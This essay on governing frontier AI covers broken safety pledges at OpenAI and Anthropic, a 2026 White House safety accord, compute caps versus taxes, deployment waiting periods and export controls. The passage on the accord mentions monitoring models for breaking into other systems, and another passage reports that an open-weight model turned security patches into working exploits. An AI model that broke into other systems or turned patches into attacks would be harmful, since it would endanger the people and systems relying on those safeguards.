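OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment, so that early coverage lacks its account. One of Fortune's sources said OpenAI had never settled whether the pledge meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. That ambiguity makes it hard to say exactly when the company fell behind, but it does not explain the reported 1 to 2%, which is below even 5% if the figures measure the same thing.

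The pledge was meant to bind OpenAI, but almost nothing enforced it. OpenAI got credit for the pledge as soon as it announced it, while the public learned of the apparent breach about ten months later, and only because insiders talked. If OpenAI had committed to a fixed number of chip-hours each quarter and let an auditor check them, a shortfall would have been visible within months. Regular disclosure of compute allocation, like the snapshot Anthropic published in 2026, would also have made the pledge more credible by exposing any shortfall.

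Anthropic faced its own test in February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in September 2023, had said that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those against helping people make chemical and biological weapons, but moved many of the more demanding measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

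One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that tests of dangerous capabilities had turned out to be ambiguous. A model might pass most quick tests of biological knowledge without anyone knowing whether it could really help make a weapon. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the future safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strongest level of protection against model theft was not currently possible. Anthropic could have redefined the later safeguards to make them easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

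The company also argued that it would fall behind less responsible developers if it stopped alone. An executive quoted by Semafor said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes another problem with the old policy: declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. That incentive could distort the evidence about its models, even though the promise was meant to show the company's caution.

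In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had gone back on its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise from an AI company worthless. From its second version, the old policy had allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund acknowledge this but say that Anthropic had let people think the promise was firmer than it was.

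They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest revision to a promise Anthropic would not keep, but they also think something valuable was lost. If Anthropic had paused at great expense, governments and rivals would have had good reason to believe it took the danger seriously. A report stating that the risk is unacceptable would have much less effect if the company that published it carried on anyway.

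In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish risk reports every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it would grade its progress. External experts would review the reports in certain circumstances. These measures give outsiders more information, including about models Anthropic uses only internally. But missing a goal carries no penalty beyond embarrassment, and Anthropic can change the goals. It had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026. Williams and Freund suggest firmer commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the safety goals. Outsiders could check those more easily than a promise to pause at a threshold nobody can measure precisely.

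The criticism does show that breaking the original promise hurt Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic accepted that damage rather than be bound to stop while its competitors continued. This is consistent with indifference to safety, but also with Anthropic's claim that falling behind would make the world less safe. Outsiders cannot tell from the broken commitment alone which explanation is right, but they can tell that the damage to its reputation was too small to hold the company to a pause.

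### A pledge that everyone could sign

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether the models break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

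The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text says governments might eventually make the measures law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

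In Spence's terms, the signatures do not separate careful companies from careless ones. All six companies signed, signing cost them little, and both kinds had equal reason to attend the ceremony. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. In his model, it would not slow the race.

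The audits could still become a useful signal, because careless companies should fail them more often. But outsiders would have to learn the results, and companies would have to lose something when they failed. For example, each signatory could post a bond, and the external auditor would decide whether to return it. Reporting only to a company's board may improve its safeguards but gives outsiders little basis for comparing it with its rivals.

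### When a warning looks like a tactic

Developers also want to be believed when they warn that AI is becoming dangerous, but a rival may suspect that the warning is meant to slow it down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses this suspicion by modelling two labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

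Because the labs fear losing the race, they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even a compelling warning then fails to make them act together, which the paper calls a hysteresis trap. A lab can make matters worse by disclosing only the most alarming evidence, because its rival may stop trusting anything it shares. Warnings are most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

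Until verification is available, a cost can help show that a lab's warning is honest, but only if a lab with a false warning would refuse to pay it. Suppose a lab says that the next generation of models is dangerous and pauses its own work first, which costs it $60 million. If its rival then pauses too, the lab gains $40 million because it loses less ground, whether or not the warning was true. If the danger is real, the lab's own pause also spares it $50 million in expected losses. An honest lab therefore gains $30 million overall, while a dishonest one loses $20 million, so the rival has good reason to believe the warning.

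If the rival's pause were worth $80 million to the lab, a dishonest warning would earn $20 million and the same sacrifice would prove nothing. Let c be the cost of the lab's own pause, d the loss that it avoids if the danger is real, and g its gain from the rival's pause. The sacrifice restores belief when

c – d < g < c

The left side means that an honest lab is willing to pause, and the right side means that a dishonest lab is not. In a tighter race, a lab gains more from holding its rival back, so it needs to make a larger sacrifice to prove its intent. The rival must also be able to verify the pause, because a lab that delayed a product but continued secret research would bear only part of the cost.

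Instead of pausing, the lab could post a bond, a deposit it would lose if independent researchers failed to confirm the danger within, say, six months. This lets the rival act before it can check the evidence, but somebody still has to be able to check it eventually. If nobody could tell a real danger from an invented one, the honest lab would be as likely to lose its deposit as the dishonest one.

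Even a warning that everyone believes may not produce restraint. A lab that proves it has found a dangerous capability also reveals that its research has advanced far enough to find it. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a verified warning helps people defend themselves but can lead a rival to make its next research investment sooner. When the rival responds this way only some of the time, paying labs to report dangers produces more warnings and makes each one more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a narrower, confidential channel can sharply reduce that likelihood.

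In the model, if a lab's only benefit from reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall expected risk of an accident, even though they sometimes accelerate the rival. The lab would keep quiet if it expected a warning to raise that risk. But a lab that also expects its warning to win it customers or lighter regulation might speak up even when the warning makes an accident more likely.

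## The case for limits instead of prices

A charge lets developers use as much compute as they are willing to pay for, and a costly signal works only if they choose to send it. Supporters of limits think the amount of compute matters too much to leave to each developer. They want governments, or the developers jointly, to decide how much compute may go into research, or how soon a new model may help build the next one.

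If a regulator knew exactly what restraint would cost each developer, it could use either a cap or a charge, because for any cap some charge would lead developers to the same quantity. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which does better when the regulator misjudges those costs.

### Weitzman's formula

Suppose a regulator wants a developer to give up 10 blocks of research compute. It expects giving up the tenth block to cost the developer $10 million in lost profit, and each further block to cost $1 million more than the last. The regulator can order the developer to give up 10 blocks, or it can charge $10 million for every block the developer uses.

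Suppose every block costs the developer $2 million more to give up than the regulator expected. The developer still gives up 10 blocks under the cap, but only 8 under the charge, because paying the charge is cheaper than giving up a ninth. It avoids the cost of giving up the other two, which is about $11 million each, or $22 million in total.

That saving is worthwhile only if it exceeds the harm the two blocks do. If each additional block the developer keeps does $3 million more harm than the one before, the two blocks do $26 million of harm, and the charge leaves society $4 million worse off than the cap. If each additional block does only $0.5 million more harm, the two do $21 million of harm, and the charge leaves society $1 million better off. These net differences are the same if costs turn out $2 million lower than expected and the developer gives up 12 blocks.

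Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost. The error is 2 in either direction, so σ² is 4. C″ is how much the cost of giving up one more block rises from block to block, which is 1. B″ is how much the benefit of giving up one more block changes from block to block. It is negative because the first blocks given up prevent the most harm. With the steep slope, B″ is −3:

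Δ = 4 × (−3 + 1) / 2 = −4

A negative Δ favours the cap, here by 4. With the gentle slope, B″ is −0.5:

Δ = 4 × (−0.5 + 1) / 2 = 1

The price is now better by 1. A larger error about costs magnifies whichever advantage there is.

Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula. As long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs, it makes charges and caps less effective by the same amount. Officials who cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe will have as much trouble setting the right cap as the right charge.

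The case for a cap is stronger if the cost of restraint and the harm from scaling rise together. For example, if AI systems began to speed up AI research, the next block of compute might become both more expensive to give up and more dangerous. Under a charge, developers would then hold back less just when restraint would benefit everyone else most. In the gentle-slope example, the charge loses its entire advantage over the cap if each block does $0.5 million more harm whenever it costs $2 million more to give up.

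The case for a price is stronger when there are many developers whose costs vary independently, because one developer's extra restraint offsets another's shortfall. If five such developers shared the same total cut, the steep-slope example would favour the price by $0.8 million. But frontier developers use similar chips and methods, so a regulator that misjudges one developer's costs will probably misjudge the others' in the same direction. This moves the result back towards that for a single developer.

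### Harm that jumps and harm that grows

B″ is largest in magnitude where a small change in quantity does sudden damage. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. It makes more sense for an official to order that number than to offer a price for flights and see how many pilots turn up, because too few would mean disaster.

For the same reason, Calero chooses a cap for sudden dangers and a tax for gradual ones. An official who wanted to stop every training run above 10²⁷ operations would find it very hard to set a tax rate that did so. Too low a rate might change little, and too high a rate would remove the flexibility that makes a tax attractive.

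This argument for a cap assumes that somebody knows roughly where the jump in harm is. In the earlier example, where a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear anywhere between 10 and 20 billion chip-hours of research, the expected harm doesn't jump anywhere, B″ is zero, and the formula favours a charge. If tests narrowed the range to between 14 and 15 billion, few policies would do better than a cap at 14 billion. To deal with uncertainty about where the jump is, Calero proposes limiting how fast capabilities grow, so that testers can catch a dangerous one as it emerges.

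Economists who studied climate change mostly favored prices. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimate that a price on greenhouse gases brings several times the net benefit of a quantity limit. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that the damage comes from all the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and five or ten years of emissions add little to that total. Each extra tonne in that period therefore does about the same harm.

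Research compute accumulates faster than greenhouse gases do. If a developer quadruples its use every year, which is how fast Anthropic's spending on compute has grown, the latest year accounts for about three-quarters of all the compute it has ever used. If danger depends on accumulated research, one year's decisions can move a developer far along the harm curve, so the climate result gives little support for a charge on compute.

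Kaplow and Shavell (2002) object that Weitzman's case for quantities holds only if the tax has a single fixed rate. Suppose the charge in the steep-slope example rose with the harm from each block. When costs were $2 million higher than expected, the developer would give up 9.5 blocks instead of 8, and the charge would beat the cap by $0.5 million. Weitzman had set such schedules aside as too complicated to draw up and keep current. Officials would also need to know the shape of the harm, which for AI may be harder to learn than the costs. In 2018 Weitzman noted that a price combined with a floor and a ceiling on quantity must do better than a price or a quantity alone, since each is a special case of the combination.

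### Two caps, and the trouble with a short pause

Calero proposes combining a hard cap on a company's yearly research compute, a progressive tax below that cap, and a second cap on the compute used in any single training run. Without the second cap, a company that normally used a tenth of its research compute for a final run could use its whole allowance to train one model with ten times as much. The second cap would also work sooner than the yearly cap, which restricts experiments and so slows the discovery of better algorithms only over the medium to long term.

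A company might try to evade the research cap by recording experiments as customer use or by splitting into several companies. Officials could compare its total compute with its customer traffic, and a very large training run would be hard to disguise. Calero concedes that caps on each company restrain only the leaders, so followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. Calero also concedes that developers learn from one another's published research, so slowing the whole field may require an overall cap as well.

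Calero is much more critical of short pauses, such as the six-month halt to large training runs that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause. When it ends, developers can train a much more capable model for the same money, so they quickly make up some of the lost time. Calero calls this stored progress an overhang.

A pause would matter most during what Calero calls a critical window, when AI is close enough to a danger that people can study and prepare for it, but has not yet reached it. Suppose developers would enter the window in 24 months and spend six months in it. A six-month pause today might delay their entry until month 30, but they would still spend only six months there. If the overhang let them move 1.5 times as fast throughout the window, they would spend only four. A slowdown that lasted through the window would give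 people more time to study the danger and prepare.

The overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce, because reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper and more tempting every year. Calero concedes that the overhang might grow more slowly under a long slowdown. Weaker demand for chips would leave manufacturers with less money and experience to improve them, and developers who are already short of chips would build up less unused capacity. A full pause might still be right if the danger would arrive abruptly and without warning signs.

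### Limits proposed in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing harm could keep up. After that essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's own company was winning the race. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI's ability to improve itself, and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

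Amodei recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it said it might lengthen, and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Earlier in November, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

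annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how a government could enforce a wait. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, the numbers that training adjusts. From then until the wait ended, it could use that version only for safety tests. Training could continue, partly because stopping it would create an overhang.

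A waiting period would delay superintelligence only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day commitment to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

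A longer gap between models would have more effect. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing only systems trained at least nine months earlier to work on AI research, so that developers could not fall back on a model that was almost as good. The project's Eli Lifland goes further in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

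The AI Futures Project's broader plan, as Gan summarises it, puts limits on the model that developers use for research, sets a monthly ceiling on risk, and requires minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. The minimum shares cap the compute available for everything else. If customers had to receive 45% of a developer's compute and safety research 20%, at most 35% would remain for capability research.

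Guaranteeing customers a minimum share of compute means that compute for safety comes from capability research, which Gan's model suggests is sensible when capability research uses a large enough share. Taking compute from customers doesn't delay new capabilities, while taking it from capability research delays them and their benefits to customers. If half of a developer's compute goes to capability research, and customers can use the compute that this research eventually frees, taking compute from customers causes the smaller loss. Above about 64%, taking it from capability research does. In one developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending is for purposes other than serving paying customers, so the minimum share looks well chosen for that company.

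The risk ceiling is harder to apply because nobody can measure the monthly chance of catastrophe. It also doesn't limit the total risk unless the dangerous period has an end date. At 0.5% a month, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9% over 18 months and 17% over three years, so a developer that slowed down but stayed at the ceiling would increase the total risk.

New York legislators have proposed letting officials decide when to limit compute, instead of setting a fixed limit in law. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 in late October. The bill would let a state office called DIGIT limit the compute that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks (StateScoop, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). The bill would cover companies that develop frontier models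 and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years.

Those companies would report every quarter how much of their AI research was automated, and would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in risk. State-licensed examiners would check their safety practices. The reports and inspections could help DIGIT see when a limit was needed and adjust it as evidence came in. But developers could not plan for a limit they had not yet seen, and DIGIT would still have to decide how much compute to allow.

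### Permits that companies can trade

A government can also cap the total amount companies use. Under cap-and-trade, each company needs a permit for every unit it uses, and companies that can cut back cheaply sell permits to those that cannot. Hsu, in *Prices versus quantities*, explains that permits, like taxes, put a price on each unit and shift the cuts to whoever can make them at the lowest cost.

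In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a cap-and-trade system for inference. They want to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help academics and smaller companies compete. They exclude training because they think capping it would damage research. Companies would receive free allowances based on how much computation they do and a benchmark for the power it should need. Suppose two companies each do 100 units of computation and the benchmark gives each 100 allowances. If the more efficient company needs only 80, it could sell the other 20 to the less efficient one, which needs 120, or save them for later years.

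In their model, a company that uses x units of computation has an error of 1/xᵏ, where k describes how quickly more computation improves performance. It pays a for each unit, and allowances trade at a price of b. Its best choice is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

If k is 1 and allowances add 21% to the cost of computation, the company uses about 9% less. The formula does not include the number of allowances the company holds, so a tax of b would reduce its use by the same amount. The scheme also does not firmly limit the industry's total use, because companies that do more computation receive more allowances. Total use falls only if the benchmark tightens quickly enough. The system might save electricity, but developers could still use the freed chips for training.

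Permits for research compute would come closer to restraining scaling, but they would have a problem that carbon markets avoid. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a company emits it but, as Calero points out, an operation used in frontier research is not interchangeable with one used in a start-up. Suppose ten companies each hold permits for 1 billion chip-hours and the leader buys all the others. The total is still 10 billion, but all of it now goes into the project most likely to reach a dangerous capability first. A regulator could restrict sales to the leader, though each restriction would reduce the savings that trading is meant to bring.

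Letting companies save permits could be even worse, because a company might store several years' worth and use them all at once. Even for ordinary pollution, in the model in Weitzman's 2018 paper, either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always does better than permits that companies can save or borrow.

### What a fixed limit gives up

Supporters of charges reply that a cap without tradable permits treats valuable and trivial work alike. Suppose two developers must each give up two blocks of compute. Each block is worth $30 million to the first and $5 million to the second, so together they lose $70 million. With a charge of $10 million a block, the first would pay and keep its blocks while the second gave up four. The total cut would be the same, but the lost value would be only $20 million. The government would also collect $10 million for every block still in use, which it could spend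 on safety research or on helping people adapt, whereas a cap raises money only if the government sells the permits.

Calero adds that a charge gives industry more certainty about cost, while a badly chosen cap could cripple it. But the $50 million saving is a gain only if the first developer's compute is no more dangerous than the second's. Developers may also disagree about the danger, and Gan cites research by Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) showing that taxes fall short in that case. A company that dismisses the risk sees less reason to hold back and can pay the charge and continue.

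## The case against charging for compute

Critics of a compute tax reject the premise, shared by supporters of charges and supporters of caps, that AI developers should use less compute for some purposes than they would choose to. They regard computing power as one of the economy's most useful inputs and expect the costs of taxing it to far exceed the benefits. Most are responding to proposals for a tax to protect jobs or replace lost revenue, so only some of their arguments also apply to a charge meant to reduce danger.

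### Productivity, jobs and investment

Ostertag (2026) argues against taxing compute in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. American productivity often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, but the Congressional Budget Office projects growth of only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. Ostertag expects AI to play a central part in any recovery, and argues that a tax on data centres or AI products would make AI more expensive to use, so fewer firms, especially small ones, would adopt it. Firms that already use AI to develop drugs, forecast the weather or detect fraud would pay more.

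Over ten years, output per hour would rise by about 15% at the lower growth rate and 34% at the higher one. Ostertag does not estimate how much of that gap AI would close, or how much of AI's contribution a tax would remove.

ITIF argues that AI threatens jobs and tax revenue less than supporters of the tax believe. At most about 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation, and many of those workers would find other work. Labour receives about 57% of national income, and that share would have to drop by 5 percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by about 0.1% a year. These are good reasons to doubt that the United States needs a new tax base now, but the historical trend is a poor guide to AI that could do nearly every job. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) models that case and finds that the most a government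 can raise from wages, as a share of output, approaches zero as income shifts to capital.

In Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, Max Gulker objects that "computing is not a vice". Governments tax cigarettes to reduce smoking, whereas computing helps people make medical advances, translate languages and solve engineering problems. He expects that using less AI would do far more harm than good, though he gives no figures.

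Gulker's own comparison of a compute tax to a carbon tax shows that an activity doesn't have to be a vice to justify a charge, since factories burn coal to make useful things. The comparison fits a flat compute tax less well, because a factory can switch to cleaner energy and keep producing, while a developer has no cleaner chip-hour to buy and can only use fewer. A discount for audited safeguards would give developers a choice similar to the factory's.

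### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

Gulker also quotes Korinek and Lockwood's remark that a compute tax would be like "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", as does the economist Brian Albrecht in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026). The remark draws on an older result. Diamond and Mirrlees's *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971) showed that a government able to set the best taxes on final goods should not also tax the goods that firms sell to one another.

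Suppose a data centre sells chip-hours at $2 each to a company that screens insurance claims for fraud. The company can screen a batch of claims in two ways, and competition keeps its price equal to its costs.

| Method | Inputs for one batch | Cost without a tax | Cost with a $1 tax per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly computers | 10 chip-hours and $60 of staff time | $80 | $90 |
| Mostly staff | 2 chip-hours and $80 of staff time | $84 | $86 |

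Without the tax, the company relies on computers and charges $80. The tax makes it switch to staff and charge $86. Customers pay $6 more, but the government collects only $2, because the company now uses just two chip-hours. The other $4 is waste, since the job now takes $84 of labour and computing when it needs only $80.

If the government instead taxed each finished batch $6, customers would still pay $86, but the company would keep the cheaper method and the government would collect the whole $6. Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2026), in *Optimal Intermediate Good Taxation*, reach the same conclusion in a model where one industry supplies another and the government must raise money by taxing sales and wages.

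Albrecht thinks the argument is especially strong for compute because so many industries use it. He adds that data centres are capital, and cites a result by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd that governments should not tax capital in the long run. If investors can easily take their money elsewhere, a tax on capital makes them build less, and workers bear the cost through lower wages.

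Diamond and Mirrlees's proof assumes that firms make no profit and that doubling every input doubles output. They call the no-profit assumption critical because, without it, part of a tax on an input might come out of profits instead of prices, and a tax on the final product might not have the same effect. The assumption may not hold for chipmakers with few competitors. Korinek and Lockwood would tax such profits directly, by taxing whatever a company earns above the return it needs to justify investing. This tax would raise money without discouraging production, so it would not slow scaling.

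### When the input does harm

Suppose each chip-hour does $1 of harm to people outside the deal. The full cost of a batch is then $90 if the company relies on computers and $86 if it relies on staff. The $1 tax that wasted $4 before now saves $4, because it leads the company to use staff, which has the lower full cost. A tax on the finished batch would not change the company's choice, since it would owe the same amount with either method.

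Taxing an input that harms others is the standard exception to the rule against taxing inputs. Korinek and Lockwood include taxes on negative externalities among the lessons of tax theory for today's economy, and Diamond and Mirrlees discuss only externalities among consumers. But under Pigou's rule, the charge still has to equal the harm. If each chip-hour did $0.30 of harm, a $1 tax would again push the company away from computers, even though relying on them would be better for society.

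A charge on the grid capacity that a data centre reserves fits the exception well, because a utility can estimate the harm. A charge on frontier research compute fits in principle if the research might produce dangerous capabilities, though the size of the harm is far less certain. A charge on every token is harder to justify as an exception, since most business use of AI probably doesn't endanger anyone. A tax to fund a universal basic income does not fit, because its purpose is to raise revenue.

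Taxes meant to protect jobs are disputed. When AI lowers someone's wages, customers or shareholders gain at least part of what the worker loses, so economists would not ordinarily count the loss as an externality. Korinek and Lockwood cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who found that a government may still do well to discourage technology that replaces workers if other ways of sharing the gains are expensive. Korinek and Lockwood think similar reasoning applies to compute, but only until labour has lost most of its value.

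Albrecht accepts Pigou's principle but argues that compute may do outsiders more good than harm. Chipmakers may learn from experience to make cheaper chips, which helps later buyers. AI may also lead to inventions whose value its developers never capture. If each chip-hour did $1 of harm and brought outsiders $0.70 of benefit, the right charge would be $0.30. If the benefit exceeded the harm, the government should pay a subsidy.

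He doubts that anyone could measure these benefits well enough to set the subsidy, and he distrusts arguments from externalities in general. But this uncertainty does not make zero the right charge, just as it did not when only harms were considered. The benefits and harms may also come from different uses of compute. A charge on frontier research alone would not change a drug company's computing bill, though it could delay the better model the company hoped to use next.

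### Moving abroad or downloading a model

A charge may also fail to reduce the harm if the compute moves abroad. Ostertag argues that an American tax would push investment out of the country while doing little to slow AI worldwide, and names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places already attracting data centres or trying to. Albrecht expects training to move to Canada, the Gulf states or anywhere else with cheap electricity and lower taxes.

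Training is easier to move than most production because developers can send the finished model over the internet. If the United States added $0.20 to a $2 chip-hour, a developer would save money by training in any country where a chip-hour cost less than $2.20, including the expense of moving. Chinese companies already train abroad for a different reason. Deutscher (2026), in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*, describes reports that they use data centres in countries such as Malaysia to get around American limits on chip exports.

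A government can block this route by taxing its own companies on all the compute they use, wherever it is. But the tax would not apply to foreign competitors, including those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are unpublished.

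China leads in open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Models that lag by some months can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

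Suppose American developers lead by four months and a charge slows them by a fifth, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Chinese developers gain one month in every five, so they catch up after 20 months. By then the most advanced AI is four months behind where it would have been without the charge, and the delay stops growing because the untaxed developers take the lead. With a nine-month lead, catching up would take 45 months and the delay would be nine months. On these assumptions, a charge in one country cannot delay the world's most advanced AI by more than that country's lead.

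The example probably exaggerates how quickly Chinese developers would catch up. Some of their progress comes from copying what the leaders have done, so they would slow down too if there were less to copy. They also have much less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. With a budget as small as theirs, it is easier to stay a few months behind than to take the lead. A charge that only commercial sellers of tokens had to pay would lose its effect faster, because a business could avoid it by downloading a model and running it on its own chips.

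### Charging the chip supplier

One reply is to collect the charge when a chipmaker sells the chip, so that it applies wherever the buyer installs the chip. Kritik Bakış's *The Case for Taxing AI* points to a 15% fee that the United States already imposes on sales of certain AI chips to China. The fee counts as an export control but works much like a tax on an AI input.

Chinese companies that rent American chips in Malaysia would pay such a charge through the rent. It would raise their costs by about the same percentage as American developers' costs, so it would change the race less than a domestic tax would. It would even apply to smuggled chips if somebody had bought them legally first.

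The evidence on open-weight models suggests that a fee would not slow Chinese developers much. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, a harsher measure than any plausible fee, yet Chinese models remain only months behind, partly because of loopholes. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes a rule of 16 November 2026 that requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and certain other countries to identify their users. The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

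If those rules work, Chinese developers will depend more on chips made in China, which an American fee cannot cover. A high fee would also push buyers in other countries toward those chips, and it would not apply to any chip already in use.

### Border charges and international agreement

With a border adjustment, a government imposes the same charge on imports that domestic producers pay, and usually refunds the charge on exports. Diamond and Mirrlees recommend a similar policy for goods that consumers buy directly from abroad, which they would tax the same as domestic goods. A border adjustment for compute would charge foreign AI services for the computing power they use.

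On 20 November 2026, Trump announced a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries, saying that China would otherwise "take all of them" (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate, starting date or mechanism, and said he had not yet told his own officials. Deutscher says it is unclear which buildings would count, since cloud companies run AI and ordinary computing in the same places. The plan aims to keep data centres in the United States, not to slow AI. If the government also charged for compute at home, the plan could stop American companies from avoiding that charge by building abroad, but foreign developers would owe nothing.

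Downloadable models are the hardest case for any border charge. A tax based on import price collects nothing from a model that its developer gives away. A tax based on training compute would need figures that a foreign developer could refuse to provide, and customs officers would have no shipment to stop. Officials could charge American cloud companies that run the model for customers, but they would struggle to find everyone who ran it privately.

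An international agreement would deal with the problem more directly, because a developer gains nothing by moving between countries that impose the same charge. The United States and China matter most, since they are home to the developers of the leading closed and open-weight models. But when Trump left to meet Xi Jinping, on the day the new chip rule came out, the two countries had only what Tang calls a "fragile truce" on trade. The United States is still trying to deny China computing power, which makes it harder for them to agree on a common charge for using it.

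China might accept a compute charge whose rate rises with use, since its developers have less compute. But under the hypothetical schedule described earlier, in which the first billion chip-hours each year are free, a developer with Z.ai's research budget would pay nothing. American companies would slow down while their closest followers continued untaxed. To prevent that, the agreement would need a limit on capabilities that also applied to followers, or a threshold low enough to include them.

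### Where critics and supporters agree

Both sides expect a compute tax to slow the use of AI. Albrecht quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who calls it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation", and disagrees only that it is sensible. Gulker and Albrecht would rather tax final consumption than compute. Korinek and Lockwood share that preference for as long as people do most of the consuming. Korinek also told the Wall Street Journal that a compute tax would raise little money.

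Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue that one tax cannot do everything its supporters want, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves little to tax. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively. The critics are divided on taxing capital. Albrecht opposes it but endorses a point by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, that the American tax code already favours machines over workers. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, disputes an estimate that labour is taxed at around 25% and equipment and software at about 5%.

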